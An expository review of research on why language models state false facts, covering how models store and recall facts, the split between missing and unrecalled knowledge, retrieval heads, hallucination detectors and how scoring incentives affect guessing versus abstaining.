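Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is Apple. They used about 1,200 sentences per model, all of which the model completed correctly. Applied to the sentence "Marie Curie won her first Nobel Prize in", the process they describe has three steps:

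1. Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of the name. The vector at "Curie" comes to include associations such as physics, radium, Paris, 1903 and 1911.
2. Attention passes the relation (here, the year of the first prize) to the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write.
3. Attention heads at that position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector, and "1903" becomes the most likely next token.

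The researchers converted each vector into a ranked list of words to see what it contained. In GPT-2, the list for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Avenger and Stark. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention layers reduced it by less than 30 percent.

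The last step selects the answer from many candidates. On average, the right answer ranked only about 1,000th among some 50,000 vocabulary tokens in the subject's vector before an attention layer moved it to first place. Attention layers made this selection in 68 percent of GPT-2's sentences, and feed-forward layers in 31 percent. When the researchers stopped the end of the prompt from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 percent.

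Several heads may contribute to one answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads attend mostly to the subject, some mostly to the relation, and some to both. In the Curie sentence, relation heads would favour many years, while subject heads would favour many things connected with Curie. Both kinds of head would favour 1903 and 1911, so the model could easily confuse the two years. The study also found that heads can extract attributes other than the one requested.

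### Where recall breaks down

Geva and colleagues examined only correct answers. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, looked for the step that fails when the answer is wrong. They gave three models factual fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether the right answer ever reached the top 1 percent of the vocabulary in the feed-forward output for the subject. If it never did, they called the mistake an enrichment error, meaning that the model had retrieved too little about the subject. If it did but the model still gave another answer, they called the mistake an extraction error.

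| Model | Correct | Enrichment error | Extraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 49.7% | 11.1% | 39.2% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 22.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 49.4% | 24.0% |

An intervention supported the distinction between enrichment and extraction errors. The researchers added random noise to the subject until the model preferred the right answer, then measured how much each layer's output contributed to the change. Lower feed-forward layers mattered most for enrichment errors, and upper attention layers mattered most for extraction errors. Noise also corrected extraction errors more often, in 55 percent of attempts compared with 14 percent for enrichment errors. One would expect this if the right answer was already available in the model but scored slightly lower than another answer.

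In extraction errors, the subject tended to be more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, while in enrichment errors it tended to be more weakly associated with both. Dating Curie's first prize to 1911 is probably an extraction error, and inventing a birthday for the village schoolteacher is probably an enrichment error.

The percentages in the table are rough. Pythia and GPT-J are similar in size and accuracy, but their errors divide in nearly opposite ways. The top 1 percent of Llama-2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and "Paris" might be among them for anyone with a French-sounding name, even if the model had not stored that person's birthplace. An enrichment error also does not prove that a fact is missing, since the model may have stored it but failed to retrieve it for that sentence.

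### Never learned or not recalled

Researchers can also test for a stored fact without examining the model's internals, by asking for it several times. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models each question six times. They counted a fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none was, and they set aside questions with one to five right answers.

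The researchers then changed the prompts for the known facts. Some new prompts contained typing errors or earlier wrong answers, while others only asked the model to be factual and precise. Depending on the prompt, the models gave wrong answers to between 4 and 24 percent of the questions they had previously answered correctly every time. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when asked to be factual, it named the Arctic fox.

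Next, they added an instruction to answer accurately regardless of any problems in the text. This corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known facts, but only 1 to 3 percent of the errors on missing facts. The difference supports the claim that only recall failures are easy to repair, but the selection of questions exaggerates the difference. The model normally got the known facts right, so almost any change of prompt might restore some of those answers, whereas it had already failed six times to produce the missing facts.

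More recently, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tried 30 paraphrases of each question, along with different instructions and sampling settings. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if at least one version produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if none does. Existing methods for reducing hallucination worked much better on semantic illusions.

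Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on inaccessible knowledge, because another paraphrase might still produce the right answer. But the rate can also be too low, because their test counts a lucky guess as evidence that the model has the fact. If a model has a 5 percent chance of guessing correctly each time, its chance of at least one success in 30 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. For 30 random guesses at a birthday, the chance is only about 8 percent. Lucky guesses therefore mainly affect results for questions with few plausible answers.

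In training, rewards can therefore help with a stored fact but rarely with a missing one, which a demonstration can supply. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the correct answers to questions it had got wrong, while strengthening the right answer in the feed-forward layers and weakening the wrong one in the attention layers. The model then correctly answered 47.6 percent of reworded versions of those questions, compared with 41.8 percent after ordinary training on the answers. It also retained 95.5 percent of its earlier correct answers, compared with 82.3 percent. But the improvement was in answers about the facts in the training questions, and training on unfamiliar facts can also encourage a model to make things up.

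### How common each failure is

The most direct recent estimate suggests that strong models store most well-documented facts but often fail to recall them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, including that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club.

A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. The model could either continue the passage or answer a question placed at the end of it. A fact counted as known only if the model correctly answered four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in the original direction ("Where did Oasis first play?") and two in reverse ("Which band first played at the Boardwalk?"). A model passed a question if it was right in more than half of the attempts the grader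 could mark as right or wrong.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models at the time, had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Yet when they had to answer immediately, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. When they could write out their reasoning first, that share fell to 11 or 12 percent. Recall failures accounted for more than 70 percent of the errors made by GPT-5.2, a later version of GPT-5.

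Smaller models lack many more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of missing facts fell from 85 percent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23 percent in the 27-billion-parameter one. Recall failures grew as the models stored more facts, reaching 33 percent of facts even when the models wrote out their reasoning. The models behind OpenAI's original figures date from 2020 to 2023, so missing facts may have caused a larger share of their errors than in newer models.

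The definitions make recall look worse than storage. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts with the passage, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds in four out of four. If a model had an independent 95 percent chance of passing each of the six tests, it would appear to store 99.75 percent of the facts (1 − 0.05²) but to know only 81 percent (0.95⁴). Results on the same fact are not independent, so the actual distortion is probably smaller.

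Other comparisons in the study do not depend on this asymmetry. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited. Without written reasoning, it recalled 84.6 percent of the stored facts from the most visited pages but only 63.3 percent of those from the least visited. Obscurity therefore affected recall much more than storage.

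Most models also did worse on reverse questions, but the difficulty disappeared when they only had to choose the right answer from a list. This suggests that they had stored the connection and could recognise it, even when they could not produce it. When models built for reasoning wrote out their reasoning, they recovered 40 to 65 percent of the stored facts they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not stored. Because the test covered simple facts, which require little working out, this also suggests that reasoning improved recall.

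The estimate covers only Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining and which contains mostly prominent facts, so it doesn't show how often models have stored details like the schoolteacher's birthday.

Searches of training data show that a model can fail to state a fact even when it appears in the data. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examined cases in which models gave the wrong universities for United States senators. For the Llama models, the correct information was often available in C4, a large public collection of web text. Meta has not released the Llama models' training data, so C4 is only a plausible stand-in. A model may also be trained on a fact without storing it.

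The same study also found that when Llama-3-70B recommended software packages that did not exist, 21 of the 29 invented names appeared in C4. Some of the names the researchers traced were private components of someone's project or functions inside another package. A model that repeats such a name has recalled it accurately from its training text, but that text does not support the claim that the package is available, so better recall would not prevent the error.

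These results weaken the simplest form of the mechanism view, that open-domain errors persist because the model lacks the facts. The strongest models usually have the information for prominent facts, so defenders of the view have to argue that recall is hard to improve. The results also lend some support to the verifiability view, because rewards from a reliable checker could improve recall. But smaller models lack many facts, and even strong models may lack some that are outside Wikipedia.

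### A lower limit on made-up facts

For facts that never appeared in training, Kalai and Vempala proved that a pretrained model must invent some if its probabilities match the text it was trained to predict. The simplest version of their result holds with at least 99 percent probability over possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × |facts| / |possible hallucinations| − 7/√*n*

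Here *n* is the number of training documents, and *M* is the number of facts that appear in exactly one document, divided by *n*. Miscalibration measures how much the model's probabilities for statements differ from how often those statements occur in real text. The third term compares the number of true statements of some type with the number of plausible false ones.

Suppose that *n* is 100 million, that 20 percent of the documents each report a fact found nowhere else, that miscalibration is 2 percent, and that the third term is negligible. The last term is 7/10,000, or 0.0007, so

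hallucination rate ≥ 0.20 − 0.02 − 0 − 0.0007 = 0.1793

At least about 18 percent of the model's outputs would then contain made-up facts.

Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how many facts the data missed. If 20 percent of the documents so far reported a fact found nowhere else, about 20 percent of new documents will report a fact that has not appeared before. A calibrated model therefore assigns about 20 percent of its probability to statements absent from its training data. But it cannot distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

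Kalai and Vempala illustrate the argument with posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these facts occurred only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it described. They contrast this with the titles of books and articles, which usually appear in many places. The bound does not predict that a model will invent titles, so invented references must have other causes, such as limited capacity. The bound concerns knowledge-gap errors and does not explain recall failures, such as getting the date of Curie's first Nobel Prize wrong.

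The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Each document contains at most one relevant fact, and none contains a falsehood.
- Nothing in the training data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. This excludes arithmetic and other facts that follow rules.
- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

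The false statements must also greatly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, the third term is 300/364, or 82 percent, and the bound falls below zero. With so few wrong answers per fact, the formula is too weak to guarantee errors at the 99 percent level, but models may still get unseen birthdays wrong.

The bound also applies only to models that are close to calibrated. A program that only repeated facts from its training data would never state a falsehood. But it would assign no probability to the unseen facts that make up 20 percent of real text, so its miscalibration would be at least 20 percent and the bound would be zero. Training after pretraining can make a model less calibrated. Kalai and Vempala point out that GPT-4's confidence on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy less well after feedback training.

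The result therefore only partly supports the mechanism view. It gives a reason, unrelated to raters, why a model makes false statements at the start of feedback training, but it does not imply that the model will keep making them afterwards.

### False answers that look true inside the model

A model could avoid some errors if its internal activity differed when it was about to state a falsehood. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that whether the activity differs depends on how the model arrives at the false answer. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu because it has a real, strong association between Obama and Chicago. The same model might say that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland when it may have no relevant association.

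The researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error an *associated hallucination*. Otherwise, they called it *unassociated*. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

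Associated hallucinations closely resembled correct answers internally. The subject's vector was about as strong in both, and the model passed on about as much information from it. When the vectors from which LLaMA produced its answers were plotted, the associated hallucinations overlapped with the correct answers, while the unassociated ones formed a separate cluster.

The researchers chose associated hallucinations for their dependence on attention to the subject, so some of the similarity follows from the definition. But the other components that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated hallucinations. The cut-off, which is the average for correct answers, is also strict. Many correct answers presumably fell below it, so some errors in the unassociated group may involve real but weaker associations.

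The table shows how well five signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROCs, so guessing gives 50 percent.

| Signal | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector at the end of the prompt | 69% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
| Vector at the subject | 65% | 91% | 57% | 81% |
| Attention to the subject | 58% | 92% | 58% | 87% |
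| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% | 46% | 89% |
| Popularity of the subject | 48% | 87% | 52% | 84% |

The signals therefore indicate whether the model is drawing on something it has stored about the subject, but they are poor evidence of whether the answer is true. A self-check based on them would catch many answers invented from nothing but miss false answers that came from a strong association. Training did not easily overcome this. When the researchers trained LLaMA to refuse questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82 percent of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions that had produced associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind.

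Associated hallucinations made up 16 percent of LLaMA's errors overall, but their share rose from about 1 percent on the least popular subjects to 29 percent on the most popular. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated hallucinations could make up more than 16 percent of the errors they see.

The experiments used two small models that answered immediately, so the limit on self-checking may be weaker in other settings. Calderon and colleagues found that stronger models could often recognise a right answer they had failed to produce. A model that generated both Honolulu and Chicago as candidates might therefore correct itself. But if it generated only Chicago, checking that answer against its own memory could repeat the association that caused the error.

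A human rater who does not look up the answer may be misled by the same associations as the model. Cheang and colleagues give "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a true statement, although Obama taught in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

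## Whether the two failures are separate inside the model

If the mechanism view is right, researchers should be able to damage a model's reading without damaging its recall, and vice versa. Evidence that the two share one process would count against that view, but separate processes would be consistent with either view.

### Switching off the heads that read

The most striking evidence that the two failures are separate comes from *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, which presents LOCOS, a method for finding retrieval heads. The paper's main test is NoLiMa, a set of questions about one sentence hidden in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The questions avoid the sentence's wording, so a model can't answer by matching words. For example, if the sentence says that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, the question might be "Who lives in Paris?"

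LOCOS scores each attention head by how much it raises the right answer when reading the hidden sentence, minus how much it does so when reading an equally long stretch of the surrounding text. The researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads by fixing the vector each head uses to choose where to read, which left its attention spread almost evenly. Disabling the top 50 heads lowered Qwen3-8B's score for matching the right answers from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling 50 heads selected by Wu and colleagues' method lowered it to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference.

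This way of choosing heads risks circularity, because disabling heads that push the model toward the right answer should lower the score whether or not those heads do the reading. The researchers therefore tried disabling heads that pushed the model toward the answer mainly from irrelevant parts of the text, and the score stayed near normal. Disabling the LOCOS heads also hurt performance on other reading tasks. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, where it must follow an object through a story.

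The same treatment left recall accuracy near its normal level. The researchers tested recall with questions about which countries various cities belong to, 100 questions about popular subjects (such as who the mother of Jesus was), and sums like 47 + 23. They averaged accuracy on the three tests to calculate the dissociation score, which is the reading loss minus the recall loss. If average accuracy fell from 90 to 87 percent, for example, the recall loss would be 3/90, or about 0.033, and with a reading loss of 1 the score would be about 0.97. In all six models tested, the LOCOS heads reached a higher peak score than heads chosen by the other methods.

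These recall tests were very easy, so they could miss a contribution from the heads. Suppose that disabling the heads lowers the score of every right answer by 2 points. If "France" led the next candidate by 6 points, the model still places Paris in France, but if "1903" led "1911" by only 1 point, the model now gets the year of Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize wrong. The heads contributed equally to both answers, but only the Curie question would reveal it. Ordinary recall failures presumably involve facts where the right answer has only a small lead.

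The two kinds of test also differed in prompt length. The model had to search thousands of tokens to answer a NoLiMa question, while the recall questions were apparently a line each. Heads that help a model handle long prompts of any kind would look like reading heads in this comparison. Asking the recall questions after a long, irrelevant document would be a fairer test.

### Damaging recall and sparing reading

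Psychologists who study brain injury face a similar problem. A patient who loses one ability and keeps another may have lost the first only because it is more demanding. Psychologists therefore usually look for a second patient with the opposite pattern, because difficulty alone cannot explain both.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found something close to the opposite pattern in OLMo-2 7B. They edited the feed-forward layers but not the attention heads. Their method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's prediction errors grow when its weights move in a given direction. A direction that many texts depend on has moderate curvature for all of them, so its average is higher than that of a direction that serves one memorised passage, which has high curvature for that passage and almost none for other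 texts.

The researchers estimated average curvature from about 20 million tokens of text, divided each feed-forward weight matrix into components, and removed the components with the lowest curvature. The edited model recited much less of its training data. It also became worse at recalling facts and at arithmetic, but its logical reasoning and ability to answer questions from a supplied text held up. Performance tended to fall more on tasks that had made more use of the removed components.

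Arithmetic behaved like recall in both experiments. It held up when researchers disabled reading heads but got worse when they removed specialised feed-forward components. The division may therefore be between using the prompt and using specialised stored material in general, including facts about the world.

The two results still fall short of a double dissociation, partly because the experiments used different models. The harder task may also have differed. The LOCOS experiment paired hard reading with easy recall, while in the curvature experiment reading was probably easier, because a question is usually easier to answer with the relevant passage than without it. Each intervention may therefore have impaired whichever ability was more fragile. Logical reasoning isn't an easy task, yet it survived, which makes this explanation less likely. A better test would apply both interventions to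 one model, using reading and recall questions that it normally answers equally well.

### A correction that helps summaries and not recall

If the two failures are separate, a remedy for one should leave the other alone. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, tested such a remedy, in work by a team that overlaps with the one behind LOCOS. Their method runs the model twice for each new token, once normally and once with its retrieval heads switched off. It then favours tokens that the normal model rates higher than the damaged one does:

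new probability ∝ *p*(normal)^(1+α) / *p*(damaged)^α

Here α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the normal model, summarising the Lisbon article, gives "Lisbon" 45 percent and "Paris" 55 percent, while the damaged model gives them 15 and 85 percent. With α = 1, the new values are 0.45²/0.15 = 1.35 for "Lisbon" and 0.55²/0.85 = 0.36 for "Paris". After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, "Lisbon" has 79 percent of the probability. When the two models give the same probabilities, the correction changes nothing. This should happen on a memory question if the retrieval heads play no part in recall.

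The method's stronger version, which increases α when the model is more uncertain, raised the factual consistency of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's summaries from 47.6 to 66.1 on an automatic measure. The table gives results for a version with a fixed α. Question scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Source of the answer | Normal | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency of news summaries | Document | 47.6 | 64.1 |
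| Natural Questions, document altered to name a different answer | Document | 60.6 | 64.4 |
| Natural Questions, original document | Document | 69.7 | 70.6 |
| Natural Questions, no document | Memory | 29.0 | 29.4 |
| TriviaQA | Memory | 56.6 | 56.9 |
| PopQA | Memory | 26.6 | 26.9 |

The recall questions here were much harder than those in the LOCOS experiment, and the model got many of them wrong, so the flat scores are better evidence that retrieval heads matter little for recall. The evidence is still indirect, because disabling the heads could weaken right and wrong answers equally, in which case the correction would change nothing even if the heads were involved.

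The correction barely helped with ordinary documents but helped more with altered ones, where the text disagrees with what the model has stored. This suggests that it works mostly by increasing the document's influence relative to competing answers. A rival method that leaves the retrieval heads alone supports that interpretation. It uses the same kind of contrast, but compares the model with and without the document. It scored 67.2 on the summaries and 74.2 on the altered documents, so increasing the document's influence worked at least as well as targeting the retrieval heads.

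### Warning signs of each error

Separate failures might also leave different traces in a model's behaviour. *The Map of Misbelief*, by Hajji and colleagues, compared two ways of detecting errors in six open models. Sampling methods generate several answers to the same question and use disagreement among them as a sign of error. The best known, semantic entropy, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Attention methods use a single answer and combine each token's probability with the model's attention to earlier text.

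Semantic entropy was the best detector of errors about the world, including invented details about things that do not exist. It did poorly on closed-domain errors. When Qwen2.5-7B answered questions about self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while a method based on attention to the input reached 0.72. The researchers suggest that a model invents a different answer each time when it has no relevant fact, but repeats the same wrong answer when a passage misleads it.

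The contrast is one-sided, since attention methods also worked fairly well on errors about the world. The closed-domain tests were also unusual in that two of the three used questions the passage could not settle, because it either lacked the answer or gave conflicting ones. Answering such a question is closer to adding an unsupported claim, or failing to abstain, than to swapping Lisbon and Geneva.

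Sampling may also be detecting inconsistency, whatever the source of the error. A model that strongly associates Curie with 1911 could give that date ten times out of ten, and semantic entropy would miss the error even though no document is involved. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found that falsehoods based on strong associations resemble correct answers internally. The detectors may therefore separate guesses from confident mistakes better than they separate open-domain from closed-domain errors.

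Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's internal activity shows if an answer came from the passage it was given or from its training. They built prompts that a model could complete from only one of these sources, removing a name from the passage if the model could already produce it and leaving it in otherwise. A simple classifier trained on the internal activity of three small models distinguished the two cases, scoring up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so differences in wording explain only part of this result. The original classifier was also at least 92 percent accurate on two other sets of questions without retraining.

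This is good evidence that reading and recall leave different traces, but it concerns answers in general rather than errors. Brink and colleagues also found that using the wrong source made errors more likely. Relying on memory when the answer was in the passage raised the error rate by about 30 percent, and relying on an irrelevant passage when the answer had to come from memory raised it by up to 70 percent. Many errors remained when the model used the right source, so confusing the sources explains only some of them.

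### When memory causes closed-domain errors

Some closed-domain errors require recall. If a summary of the Lisbon article adds "who won two Nobel Prizes", the model must have taken that fact from its weights. It recalled the fact correctly but should not have added it to the summary. If it had added "who won three Nobel Prizes", the addition would be both unsupported by the article and a product of faulty recall. Source-contradicting errors can also begin in memory, as when a model attends to the right passage but stored knowledge overrides it.

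Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, found that reading from the prompt can work partly by suppressing recall. They studied models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as the wrong artist for a painting, followed by a question that either named the painting or showed a picture of it. They used only facts that the model could recall when nothing contradicted them.

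The models followed the text more often when the question used a name instead of a photograph. When asked what country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave its stored answer 2 percent of the time if the question named the building and 83 percent of the time if it showed a photograph. The gap varied widely, and the larger Gemma-3-27B had almost none on this question.

To find the cause, the researchers stopped the tokens of the name from attending to the false statement. The model then shifted towards its stored answer. Most of the shift disappeared when they also restored the outputs of the feed-forward layers at the name to their normal values. So attention to the statement normally weakens the feed-forward layers that would supply the stored fact. When the subject is shown in an image, the model takes longer to identify it, and the suppression comes too late. The resulting error looks like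 a failure to read the statement, but it happens because the model's recall of the stored fact was not suppressed.

Researchers disagree on how general this suppression is. Brink and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who traced the two kinds of knowledge through largely distinct attention circuits and concluded that the two signals coexist instead of directly suppressing each other. Both accounts could be right for different models or prompts, but in either case the two signals have to combine before the model writes a word.

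Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, examined attention heads that affect whether a model follows a stored fact or a conflicting statement in the prompt. Earlier research had identified heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B that favour the stored fact. A typical prompt contains a false sentence, such as one giving Indonesian as the official language of Australia, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. Multiplying the attention of two such heads in GPT-2 by ten raised the number of true completions from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

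This could mean that the heads detect falsehoods, or that they suppress copying of any kind. Campregher and colleagues distinguished the two by putting the true answer in the prompt instead. Strengthening the heads now made both models less accurate, so the heads suppress copied text whether it is true or false. GPT-2 gave the right answer less than 70 percent of the time, even though the prompt contained it.

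The heads also do little for recall itself. In 62 percent of GPT-2's prompts, the right answer appeared within the subject's name, so the model could copy it. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71 percent of those cases but in only 23 percent of the others. The much larger Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints.

The finding is evidence both for and against treating the two failures as separate. The heads act on copying and not on recall, so the two processes are at least partly separate. But the same heads influence whether a model follows its document or its memory. Strengthening them would prevent the model from repeating a falsehood in the prompt but also make it more likely to contradict an accurate document.

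### Replacing attention altogether

*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) compared Pythia models, which use attention, with Mamba models, which instead carry forward a compressed running record of the text. Both families were trained on the same text, so the researchers could pair models of similar size.

Sadi and colleagues asked the models to answer from a text in which one line stated a falsehood, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Answering "Canberra" is then a source-contradicting error. They also asked the largest pair 200 hard factual questions with no text, and each model got 3 right. They conclude that removing attention changes how models handle a supplied text and leaves failures of recall unchanged.

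The recall result is weak because a test on which both models score 1.5 percent can hardly show a difference. The study's other data provide a better comparison, since the researchers asked every model for the same 111 facts from memory before adding the texts. The table leaves out the smallest pair, which often failed to read the planted line.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts recalled without a text, of 111: Pythia | Facts recalled without a text, of 111: Mamba | Planted falsehoods repeated, of 666: Pythia | Planted falsehoods repeated, of 666: Mamba |
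|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 | 54 | 646 | 427 |
| 1B / 790M | 27 | 97 | 653 | 542 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 | 105 | 648 | 186 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 | 103 | 650 | 566 |

Mamba recalled more of these easier facts in every pair, and more than three times as many in one pair. Some of the difference may come from how the models responded to the question format. But the table doesn't support the claim that changing the architecture affected only reading.

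Greater knowledge does not explain why Mamba repeated fewer falsehoods than Pythia. On facts that both 2.8-billion-parameter models knew, Pythia repeated the falsehood from the longer texts in 264 of 279 cases and Mamba in 210. The largest Mamba model could also take answers from the text, since it usually answered correctly when the text contained a true fact it did not know, though this check covered only eight facts. It may still have read a statement less reliably when the statement contradicted a fact it had stored.

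How well a model has learned a fact also affects how often it contradicts a document. Across the four pairs, Mamba followed the longer texts for 67 percent of falsehoods about capitals but only 35 percent of those about who wrote well-known books, where the name and the title are closely linked. Pythia also followed the text least on authorship, at 83 percent. If reading and recall were fully independent, the strength of the stored fact would not matter.

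### From separate components to separate errors

Like the earlier masking experiments, the LOCOS experiment shows that models need certain attention heads to read the source. It doesn't show that intact models make errors because those heads fail. The evidence on natural errors is mixed. Some studies found that retrieval heads were inactive during errors, while others found that the model had attended to the right passage.

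A successful repair does not identify the cause of an error either. In a separate experiment, Sadi and colleagues collected 111 answers in which a model stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. When they replaced the first wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with later errors fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. Inserting a different wrong fact worked about as well, and the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases when asked the question on its own. The drop is therefore not good evidence that the models knew the right fact and were misled by their own first mistake. Similarly, the gains from DeCoRe show that giving the document more weight improves summaries, but several explanations of the original errors are compatible with that result.

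Separation is also common inside these models, so finding it between reading and recall proves less than it seems to. Attention heads chosen for copying exact words mattered much less for questions that avoid the text's wording, so reading itself divides into partly separate abilities. Open-domain errors divide too. Gema and colleagues tested an older method that steers a model using examples from TruthfulQA. It raised the share of answers on that test that were both true and informative from 44.6 to 66.1 percent, but lowered accuracy on PopQA from 26.6 to 15.6 percent. Resisting a popular myth and recalling an obscure fact evidently require different abilities. With this many divisions, there is no special reason to think that the one between closed-domain and open-domain errors explains how training affects them.

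Experiments on open models of up to about 30 billion parameters have established that reading depends on a small set of attention heads that easy recall does not need. There is also good evidence that read and recalled answers leave different internal traces, and that stored knowledge can cause closed-domain errors. It is an inference that ordinary errors divide along the same boundary, and the evidence on overrides and unsupported additions counts against it. It is also an inference that separate components lead to different rates of improvement under feedback training, because none of these experiments measured such training.

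A narrower version of the mechanism view fits the evidence better. Many closed-domain errors depend on whether the model follows the document or a conflicting fact it has stored, so a general adjustment in favour of the document can correct them. DeCoRe and the competing method made such an adjustment without training or a rater, and summaries improved. When the prompt contains no document, the adjustment has nothing to strengthen, so it leaves open-domain errors unchanged.

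Researchers could test directly whether feedback training makes this adjustment. They could apply a classifier like Brink and colleagues' to a model before and after each stage of training, retraining the classifier each time, and check whether closed-domain errors fall as more of the answers come from the document. If errors fell without this shift, even the narrower version would lose much of its support.

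## Why a missing fact need not produce a false statement

If a model has never stored the village schoolteacher's birthday, it can't give the right date, but it could still say "I don't know". So the missing fact doesn't explain why the model makes up a date. This is the main objection to the mechanism view, because it means training could remove knowledge-gap errors without supplying any facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

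### The same ignorance, different numbers of errors

Real models show the same pattern less clearly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked two small OpenAI models each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA twice, once on its own and once with a note saying that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

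| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When o4-mini and GPT-5-mini had to guess, they were about equally accurate, so they probably had access to similar numbers of these facts. Yet on the plain questions, o4-mini made nearly four times as many false statements as GPT-5-mini. Adding one instruction raised GPT-5-mini's errors by about the same factor, with no change to its weights. Gaps in what a model knows or can recall limit how many questions it can get right, but how many of the rest become false statements depends on how often it abstains.

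### Knowing when to abstain

A defender of the mechanism view can reply that a model may also lack the ability to abstain well. A model that always abstains is never wrong, but to be useful it has to separate the questions it can answer from those it can't. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a rebuttal of their paper, objects that a model can respond to incentives for honesty only if it can detect that a fact is absent. It argues that hallucination comes from the architecture and would persist whatever the incentives.

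The figures for GPT-5-mini suggest that this is overstated. Telling the model to guess made it answer another 61.7 percent of the questions, but the share of questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on only about 9 percent of the questions it had previously declined. It was right on 43 percent of those it answered without being told to guess. Its decisions to decline therefore partly separated the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right, though more than half of the answers it gave without that instruction were still false. The evidence on internal signals of ignorance is similar, since those signals are much better at detecting answers that have no basis than false answers based on a strong association.

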